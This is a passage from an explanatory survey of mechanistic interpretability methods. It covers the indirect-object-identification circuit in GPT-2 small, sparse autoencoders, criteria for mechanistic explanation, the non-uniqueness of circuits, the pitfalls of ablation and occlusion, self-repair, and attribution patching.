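Wang and colleagues discovered these steps in reverse order, using a version of activation patching called path patching. They took one head's activation from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, inserted it along a single route (for instance, straight to the logits), and measured how much the gap between the two names' logits changed. This led them first to the name movers, then to the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back through the network.

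The name movers are the best-explained part. When Wang and colleagues calculated what each one would write if it attended fully to a given name, that name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation uses the head's weights, so the copying isn't just a pattern in the test sentences. The evidence about position is also good. Altering the position information from the duplicate token and induction heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

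Wang and colleagues located other parts without explaining them. They don't know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They didn't examine how the weights of the duplicate token heads detect a repetition, or how the induction heads, which usually help to predict the next token, supply a position here. Two "negative name movers" attend to a name and then lower its logit, and the suggestion that this keeps the model from being overconfident is a guess. The largest gap is the MLP blocks, groups of ordinary neurons in every layer that process each token's numbers separately. Removing any one block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of those later blocks together destroyed the model's ability to do the task.

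The circuit's test results were mixed. With all the other heads replaced by their average activations, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit gap. But a smaller circuit that left out the negative name movers and some backup heads did about as well, so a good score on this test doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Removing every name mover from the model lowered the gap by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the resulting logit gaps. The gaps were usually similar, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal made them differ by up to 3.09, most of the original gap of 3.56. The model evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit doesn't include.

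The explanation did lead to a new prediction that if the model works by ruling out the repeated name, repeating both names should make errors more likely. The model originally favored the wrong name in 0.7% of cases. This rose to 23% when a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was added in the middle, but was 0.4% when the addition mentioned John again instead. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

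### Finding parts with a sparse autoencoder

The IOI circuit is made up of attention heads, which the architecture already defines as separate units. Features are harder to find, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction almost perpendicular to the others. This works as long as only a few features are active at once.

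A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separately trained network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a list of activations a, the standard version computes

encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

decoder: â = W_dec z + b_dec

and training minimises

loss = |a − â|² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The list z usually has many times more entries than a. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the dictionary, and a direction together with its activation zᵢ is called a latent. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction â. The second penalises activity in z, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Researchers keep the columns of W_dec at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions.

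Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three features, with directions spread evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, at strength 2, the neurons' activations are (−1, 1.73), and it isn't obvious from these two numbers that they come from a single feature. An encoder whose rows are the three directions, with all biases at zero, converts the activations to −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU changes these to 0, 2 and 0. The decoder then returns twice the second direction, which is the original pair of activations. However, if the first two features are both present at strength 1, the same encoder and ReLU give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the reconstruction is half the size of the original activations. The method therefore depends on features rarely occurring together.

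Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that sparse autoencoders find features without prior assumptions, partly because a researcher who trains one has already assumed that features are sparse and correspond to directions in activation space. Variants that keep only the strongest latents add the assumption that weak activations are rarely important.

After training, researchers label a latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most. A label such as "legal language" describes when the latent is active. Researchers have to intervene on the latent to find out how the model uses it. Comparing the latent with random baselines helps show whether it reflects anything the model learned.

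### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

- Model-level: the explanation concerns the neural network, not the larger system that samples its outputs, calls tools or rewrites prompts.
- Ontic: it refers to real entities in the network, not to idealisations that merely help people think about it.
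- Causal-mechanistic: it follows a chain of causes step by step, without gaps. A correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose isn't enough.
- Falsifiable: it yields testable predictions, as the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) puts it.

Their stated aim is to separate mechanistic work from other approaches, including explanations in terms of human concepts. The best-known concept-based method is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A researcher collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on those images from its activations on random images. The classifier gives a "stripes" direction. For the class "zebra", the TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which a small step in that direction raises the zebra logit.

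All the methods below can be model-level, although SHAP works just as well on a whole system. The other conditions divide them more.

| Method | Real parts of the network? | Causal chain? | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | No, only inputs | The two ends, with nothing in between | A different score on recalculation, but few predictions about new inputs |
| Grad-CAM | Yes, one layer's activations | One link, from that layer to the output | Covering the highlighted region changes nothing |
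| Attention map | Yes, weights that a head computes | Where the head reads, but not what it writes | Patching the head changes nothing |
| Linear probe | Unclear, since a separate classifier picks the direction | None, only a correlation | The probe fails on new inputs |
| TCAV | Unclear, since the direction depends on the chosen images | One link, from the direction to the output | A larger step in that direction has no effect |
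| SAE latent | Unclear, since the latent belongs to a second network | None until someone intervenes on it | The intervention lacks the predicted effect |

Requiring an explanation to be falsifiable excludes little, because each of the six methods can support some testable claim. Requiring a causal chain excludes all six as complete explanations, but the distinction is less clear when researchers use them as steps in a longer argument. In GPT-2 small, name mover heads and negative name mover heads attend to names in much the same way, but name movers raise the logit of the name and negative name movers lower it, so an attention map alone would give the wrong idea about one of them. Wang and colleagues still used attention maps to characterise the heads, together with patching and calculations from the weights.

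Probes, concept vectors and latents can become part of a mechanistic explanation in a similar way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests, which they credit to Harding, for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and inserting the pattern where the property is absent must cause a predictable error. In the OR network, h2 passes all three tests as a representation of "both inputs are on". Among the binary inputs, it is active only at (1, 1), and the output there depends on it. Copying its value of 1 from (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) lowers y from 1 to 0, because the network subtracts an excess that isn't there. A successful probe establishes only that the activations carry the information. If the direction it finds also passes the other two tests, there is little reason to deny that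 it is a real part of the network.

The causal condition may also be too strict. The IOI circuit leaves out what the MLP blocks contribute, so its causal chain has a gap. Applied literally, the condition would exclude one of the most detailed circuits anyone has worked out, so it makes more sense to treat the condition as a matter of degree.

### The argument from functional organisation

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) object less to the individual methods of explainable AI than to how researchers use them. They say the field follows a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods, identify situations where someone needs an explanation, and match a method to each situation. They grant that this works for narrow purposes, such as using LIME to help people judge which of two classifiers is better. But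 they argue that the separate explanations, even taken together, don't explain the system's functional organisation, meaning what the parts do and how they work together. In their view, people need to understand this organisation to predict how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

For example, sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple can make CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classify the apple as a phone. A saliency map that highlights the label shows that it mattered, but not why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of something and to written words for it. These neurons give reason to expect that labels would mislead the model in many other cases.

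Kästner and Crook's main example of success is a curve-detecting circuit of about 50,000 parameters in five layers, which Olah's team found in InceptionV1. The team sorted neurons into families and traced the connections between them. They also tested the neurons on artificial curves, to rule out that the neurons recognised only particular curved objects. Finally they set the weights of a new network by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, one that a wrong hypothesis would probably have failed. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2026) recommends the same sequence of decomposition, localization and recomposition.

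Kästner and Crook reply to several objections. Neuroscientists have used such methods for decades without explaining the brain, but AI researchers know every weight of an artificial network and can run any experiment on it. New large models may appear faster than anyone can study them, but findings about one model may carry over to others, and the effort may be worthwhile where failures are dangerous. Networks may not divide neatly into parts, but the parts needn't be neurons or layers, and researchers can find out how well a given network decomposes only by trying to decompose it.

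The objection from size is harder to answer. Kästner and Crook point out that nobody has to inspect every parameter, since patterns recur and a fairly abstract description may be enough. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so a paragraph seems unlikely to capture its behaviour, and that if one could, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same job. This argument is weak against an explanation of a single behaviour, such as IOI, but it does count against the "holistic" explanation of a whole system that Kästner and Crook want. Their own best example covers one function in the early layers of an image classifier. Some researchers have since moved away from the goal of complete reverse engineering.

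Kästner and Crook also draw the distinction differently from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Kästner and Crook distinguish mechanistic research by its coordinated use of many methods to test hypotheses, and a saliency map can be one of those methods.

### Several explanations for one network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether each behaviour of a network has a single correct mechanistic explanation, as one might expect if such explanations describe what the network really computes. They used networks small enough to check every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

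They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then listed the ways to label each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 536 per subnetwork.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could serve as each algorithm's intermediate variables. To check a match, they replaced an intermediate value with the one from another input, in both the algorithm and the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in a combined total of 159 different ways.

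The OR network shows how this can happen. On the four binary inputs, h1 alone gives 0, 1, 1 and 2. If anything above 0.5 counts as a 1, h1 alone is a perfect circuit for OR. The ambiguity disappears once the exact output matters, since h1 alone gives 4 at (2, 2) and the network gives 1. Some of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted might fail a more demanding test in the same way. But adding noise to the training inputs didn't solve the problem, and it was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the trained networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which offers some hope for large models, since they learn many tasks.

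Some evidence suggests that real language models have the same problem. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, which is Simba in this example. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and found that two subsets with no neurons in common could often each produce this effect alone. Among the questions where patching all 12 neurons worked, this happened for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "unsure" after seeing some of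 the results.

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues discuss, is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable, but users can judge a LIME surrogate by its usefulness too, so someone who gives this reply can no longer say that mechanistic explanations are better because they describe the actual computation.

Researchers could also adopt stricter criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable, and that without requiring minimality, one can always make a new circuit by adding a variable that doesn't affect the output. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of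 the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component.

Williams and colleagues reject the expectation that a network has one correct decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which is the true level, and different decompositions of a network can likewise suit different purposes. This is a good answer when two explanations describe different levels, but it doesn't help with Méloux and colleagues' results. They kept the purpose and the level fixed, and two explanations that assign different logic gates to the same neuron can't both be right about what it computes.

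### How consistent and specific are circuits?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether a task's circuit stays the same across examples and whether it differs from the circuits for other tasks. They studied five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions.

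For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every component with a fast estimate of the effect of patching it, and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit was the set of components kept in at least half of the examples. They did this for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and then for single MLP neurons. To measure specificity, they removed a task's own circuit and compared the drop in accuracy on that task with the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

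| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the removed circuit is the task's own | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

In each cell, the first figure comes from a scoring method based on integrated gradients and the second from one based on LRP. With both methods, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent between examples but hardly specific to their tasks, while the neuron circuits were specific but varied greatly. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE latents were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

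The choice of scoring method also had a large effect. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, on a scale where 1 means identical. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with the method based on integrated gradients, overlapped by 0.56. A reported "circuit for addition" may therefore depend as much on the scoring method as on the task.

These circuits list high-scoring parts without explaining what each part computes. The results are therefore a reason not to treat such a list as an explanation, but they count less against work like the IOI study, which tests what individual heads do. Overlap between circuits is not necessarily a defect. Of the 17 components common to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B, 14 were MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani suggest that a model may reuse general-purpose operations much as it reuses retrieval across contexts.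 Still, if every task needs the same blocks, finding them in a circuit reveals little about any one task. Li and Subramani also removed only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's. This worked as hoped only for addition, where the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

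## Removing inputs and removing internal components

Li and Subramani tested their circuits by removing components from a model and measuring how much accuracy it lost, a method usually called ablation. Researchers who explain image classifiers use a similar method, usually called occlusion, when they cover part of a photograph with a grey square and measure the fall in the classifier's confidence. In both cases the researcher replaces some numbers in the computation, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the new output with the old one.

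Removing inputs and removing internal components are closely related. In the OR network, the part after the hidden layer computes y = h1 − h2, a function with inputs h1 and h2. Setting h1 to 0 is therefore an ablation in the full network and an occlusion in that part. A researcher can split a deep network at any layer in the same way, so any method that scores inputs by removing them can also score activations.

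### Three choices behind 26 methods

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, found that 26 existing methods, including SHAP and LIME, all measure what happens when inputs are missing. In an extended version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), they identify the reasoning with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one and credits that one with the difference in the outcome. The 26 methods differ in three choices:

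- How to remove an input. The researcher has to decide what the output would be if only the inputs in some set S were present. Replacing the rest with zeros is one option. Averaging the output over values taken from other examples is another.
- Which behaviour to measure. This gives each set S a value u(S), such as the probability of one class or the average error over a dataset.
- How to summarise the effects. There are usually too many values of u(S) to show anyone. The researcher can report the effect of removing each input alone, u(all) − u(all but i), or combine many sets into one score per input, as Shapley values do. It is also possible to pick out a single important set.

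| Method | Stand-in for a missing input | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero | One prediction | Effect of removing each input alone |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over the dataset | Effect of removing each input alone |
| LIME for images | A default such as grey | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear fit |
| SHAP | Average over values in the data | One prediction | Shapley values |
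| Meaningful Perturbations | A blurred version | One prediction | A small set whose removal lowers the output |

Since the choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could combine them into more than 60 new methods. They also point out that some existing methods don't fully remove anything. Blurring a photograph, for example, leaves large shapes such as mountains visible. Plain gradients fall outside the framework because an infinitesimal change to an input doesn't remove it.

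Ablation involves the same three choices. The behaviour measured might be the difference between two names' logits, as in the IOI study, or the distance between the ablated model's output and the original's. The simplest summary is the effect of ablating one component at a time, but Zhang and colleagues also list counterparts to the more elaborate summaries used for inputs. Neuron Shapley computes Shapley values for neurons, and COAR fits a linear model to components much as LIME does to inputs.

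Circuit discovery also has a counterpart in input removal. Several of Covert and colleagues' 26 methods look for the set of inputs S that maximises u(S) − λ|S|, where |S| is the size of the set and λ sets the penalty for size. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines circuit discovery as the same problem with the sign reversed, choosing the connections that minimise the loss when everything else is ablated, plus a penalty for the number of connections.

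### Stand-ins for a missing component

Zero ablation sets a component's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's activation on another input picked at random. Activation patching also uses an activation from another input, but the researcher chooses an input that usually differs from the original in one respect. Such an input shares most of its content with the original, so the patched activation can still carry information about the original input.

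Li and Janson's optimal ablation replaces the activation with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f with the component set to a, f)]

Here f is the original model's output, L measures the difference between two outputs, and E averages over the task's inputs. In practice, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent.

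At (1, 1) in the OR network, h1 is 2, h2 is 1 and y is 1. Replacing one neuron at a time gives these outputs:

| Stand-in | Output with h1 replaced | Output with h2 replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1 | 2 |
| Mean over the four binary inputs (1 for h1, 0.25 for h2) | 0 | 1.75 |
| Activation from a random binary input | −1, 0, 0 or 1 | 2, 2, 2 or 1 |
| Activation from (1, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant for squared error | 0 | 1.75 |
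| Optimal constant for absolute error | 0 | 2 |

With zeros, h1 moves the output by 2 and h2 moves it by 1, so h1 looks twice as important. With activations from (1, 0), each moves it by 1 and they look equally important. The optimal constant depends on how the researcher measures error: for h2 it is the mean, 0.25, with squared error and the median, 0, with absolute error. (It matches the mean or median so neatly only because the output here is a plain difference of the two neurons.)

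An input's measured importance also depends on the value that replaces it. At (1, 1), replacing x1 with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing it with −1 lowers the output to 0. Similarly, replacing a pixel with black, grey or a blurred value can give three different scores.

### Unnatural inputs and unnatural activations

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that covering up pixels can give a misleading measure of how much information they held. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their classifier was right 76.68% of the time. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks of the same design, trained from scratch on images with 90% of their pixels missing, reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore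 still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

Their remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) builds on this result. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trained new networks, and measured how far accuracy fell. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine scores from several noisy copies of an image, did far better.

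Retraining has its own problems. Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network isn't the one the scores were meant to explain. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, also found that the test favours blurry maps. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because one large hole destroys more of an object than scattered gaps do. On a set of bird photographs, networks reached 71% accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28% when the missing half was a single randomly placed rectangle. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so their good results may partly reflect the same bias.

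Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue instead, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, that replacing the features is clearly what changed a given trained model's prediction. The problem, they say, is that the model was not trained to handle such inputs, so its output depends on accidents such as its random starting weights. Suppose a model has learned to judge the sentiment of single words, and a researcher removes a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the mask symbol, about which it has learned nothing.

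Their remedy is to also train the model on a copy of each example with most of its words removed. This lowered accuracy on complete texts by 0.7 points on average, but removing words then reduced accuracy by up to 22.9 points less than it did without this training. In models trained only on complete texts, replacing words with zeros lowered one model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the same words with the mask symbol.

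Ablating an activation, like removing part of an input, can give later layers values unlike those they normally receive. Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of what the activation conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement value conveys something false or something that conflicts with the other activations. Setting h1 to 0 at (1, 1) is spoofing, because h1 = 0 means that no input is on, while h2 = 1 means that both are. No input produces this combination, and the resulting output of −1 never occurs in the intact network.

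To learn what a component contributes, a researcher needs to measure only the effect of deleting the information it conveys about the current input. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all delete this information completely, so any damage beyond that of optimal ablation must come from spoofing, the disruption caused by the replacement value. Li and Janson compared the four methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. For a typical component, at least two thirds of the importance measured by the other three methods therefore came from the replacement value.

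The value that replaces an ablated component also affects how good a circuit looks. Under the other kinds of ablation, Li and Janson found circuits smaller than Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit with losses 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower, which makes the hand-built circuit look close to the best possible. Optimal ablation chooses its constants to minimize loss, so it is bound to give lower losses. When applied to a circuit, it fits one constant for each ablated component. These constants can't carry information about a particular prompt, but they might carry information about the task, such as that the next word should be a name, so some of the improvement may come from the constants rather than the circuit.

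Copying activations from real runs can still produce combinations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge, but combining the first value of one with the second value of the other gives (r, r), which lies outside. The same can happen with any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In the OR network, copying h2 = 0 from a run on the input (1, 0) into a run on (1, 1) gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, values that each occur naturally but never together.

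Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it has no effect on the later layers. They call it pernicious if it triggers a pathway that natural inputs never use, since the intervention might then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could tell when this happens. They planted extra pathways in four language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an intervention that pushes later layers outside their usual range can activate them. Switching the pathways off shows which interventions depended on them. On a pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were, by two of the usual distance measures.

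Staying close to natural activations is therefore a weak safeguard. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that patched activations in the model Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. Its comparison of two positions in the text is better evidence. Patching one position produced a 24.3% recovery in the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position disturbed the activations about as much but produced no recovery.

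Liu and Chen's detector keeps each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs and measures how much of the answer disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their range. This result is reassuring, but the detector often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on one grammar task, but only for interventions that Liu and Chen barred from using the model's main directions.

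Interventions automatically tuned for success were especially likely to use the planted pathways. Optimal ablation also tunes its constants, so a low loss doesn't prove that the later layers are working normally.

### Redundant inputs and layers that compensate

Removal can also make something important look useless, as with each of the OR network's inputs at (1, 1). The 63.53% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels suggests that photographs are highly redundant. In a remove-and-retrain test, accuracy may not change until the last of several redundant inputs is removed. Hooker and colleagues therefore removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels and looked for sudden drops in accuracy.

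Components can be redundant in this way too, but in language models the remaining components also respond to the ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

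When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A toy example shows how a later component's increased contribution can hide an earlier component's role. Suppose one component outputs u, and a later component outputs 0 if it receives u and u if it doesn't. Their sum is u whether or not the first component is ablated.

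Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small, which compensate when other heads are removed. They suspected that these heads were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation, which they call self-repair, for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. It varied so much from token to token that no fixed correction would work, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

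Possibly 30% of this self-repair involves no backup component. Before a transformer computes its logits, LayerNorm divides the final activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Ablating a head usually makes the activations smaller, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the other components' contributions grow. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest and found this amplification on 91% of them with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. The choice of replacement activation can therefore affect how much the rest of the network compensates, as well as how much damage the ablation does.

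Covering one pixel leaves its neighbours unchanged, so redundant pixels don't pose this second problem. Inside a network, a small ablation effect could mean that a component does very little, or that other components compensated for its removal. Comparing the direct and total effects helps distinguish these cases, as does ablating the suspected backup components at the same time.

### Testing an explanation by removal

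Researchers also use removal to check explanations they already have. Hase and colleagues use two scores for a set of words that is supposed to explain a classification. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence after removing those words, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall after removing all the other words, and it should be small. The corresponding tests for images are deletion, which removes the highest-scoring pixels, and insertion, which adds them to a blank or blurred image.

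Researchers can similarly test whether a circuit is necessary by ablating it and checking whether the model fails at the task. To test whether it is sufficient, they ablate everything else and check whether the circuit still works. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the logit gap in a sufficiency test of this kind.

Both tests are needed because they can give opposite results. At input (1, 1), x1 passes the sufficiency test but fails the necessity test in the OR network, and the reverse is true in the AND network.

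Sufficiency seems to be the easier test to pass. Hooker and colleagues reversed ROAR, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest, and all the methods performed about the same. All 85 of Méloux and colleagues' XOR subnetworks passed a sufficiency test, so passing it did little to single one out.

A search that directly optimizes either score can do well without finding a better explanation. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept whichever scored best. With the same computing budget, this beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. Some of the winning sets scored below zero, meaning the model was more confident when given only those few words than when given the whole text.

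Random search produced lower comprehensiveness scores on every dataset, by up to 24 points, when the models had also trained on partial texts. The higher scores had therefore depended partly on the models' unfamiliarity with partial texts. Similarly, when a program finds a circuit by minimising the loss under one kind of ablation, the circuit may do well partly because of that choice of ablation. The evidence for the circuit would be stronger if it also did well under a kind of ablation that the program hadn't used.

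### How components differ from pixels

The main advantage of patching over removing inputs is control. A researcher can copy an activation from a prompt with one name changed to test how the component responds to that name in particular. Patching also uses activations from real runs of the network, whereas covering part of a photograph with a grey square creates an unusual image. This second advantage is limited because SHAP, as usually implemented, also fills gaps with real values from other examples, and real values can combine unnaturally in both cases.

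Retraining helps less with unnatural activations than with unnatural inputs. If a researcher removed an attention head and retrained the model, other heads could learn to perform its function. The retrained model might then perform well using a different mechanism from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

The experimenter also has to choose which internal units to remove. An image is already divided into pixels, though a researcher may group them into patches. In a network, the unit could be a neuron, a direction, an attention head or a whole layer. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, but acknowledged that this was probably too coarse and that the correct unit was still unclear. The choice affects the conclusions, as it did those about the specificity of Li and Subramani's circuits.

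A component's score is harder to interpret than a pixel's, because anyone can see where a pixel is in the picture. Some internal activations, however, still correspond to a place in the image. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that inserts the activations for one patch of an image into a run on a neutral image and uses the effect as that patch's score. This method produces an input attribution by intervening inside the network.

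Most components have no such link. Zero ablation of h1 lowers the output by 2, but a researcher can't tell from this number that h1 counts the inputs that are on. To learn that, the researcher has to examine the neuron's weights or compare its activations on different inputs. Some components may have no simple description in terms of the input. McGrath and colleagues suggest this about the late MLP blocks that push down the top answer, because those blocks respond to the model's own intermediate results.

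## Gradient attribution inside the network

Activation patching takes a separate run of the model for every component or connection a researcher tests. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLP blocks, because each of these nodes adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which every later node reads. Patching every edge on 1,000 prompts would take more than 32 million runs, and larger models have more edges and run more slowly.

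A single backward pass gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation. This efficiency had already made saliency maps attractive for images with thousands of pixels. For the same reason, circuit researchers applied the mathematics of saliency inside the network a few years after Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency maps.

### From patching to a gradient

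Let z be a component's activation on the original prompt and z′ its activation on the other, chosen prompt, which researchers call the corrupted prompt. Let L(z) be the quantity measured at the output, such as the gap between two names' logits, as a function of this one activation. Patching measures L(z′) − L(z). A Taylor expansion around z gives

L(z′) = L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z + terms in higher powers of (z′ − z)

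Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, drops the higher powers:

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

When z is a list of numbers, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt to record z and z′, then runs one backward pass on the original prompt to get the gradients. After that, scoring another component takes only a multiplication. The estimate is exact if L changes linearly between z and z′.

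Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from node u to node v,

EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

The input to node v is the sum of earlier outputs, so all edges into v share the same gradient. The edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

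Hanna and colleagues point out that input attribution already had this formula. Gradient times input with a baseline gives token t the score

(zₜ − z′ₜ) · ∂M/∂zₜ

where zₜ is the token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it), z′ₜ is the baseline's embedding, and M measures performance. Since Hanna and colleagues set L = −M, the two changes of sign cancel and the formulas match. EAP uses an internal activation where the older method used an input, and a corrupted prompt where it might have used a black image. *MINAR* (2026), which adapts circuit discovery to networks that process graphs, adds that EAP approximates patching in much the way that gradient times input approximates occlusion.

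### Poor estimates and good circuits

Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching on a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The two were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the slope of the best-fitting line suggested that the estimates were about twice the true effects. To see why, the researchers gradually moved the activations of some outlying edges from z to z′. The output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the effect.

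Yet EAP was good at recovering circuits people had already found by hand. On two of three tasks, it separated the known circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time and checks each removal by real patching.

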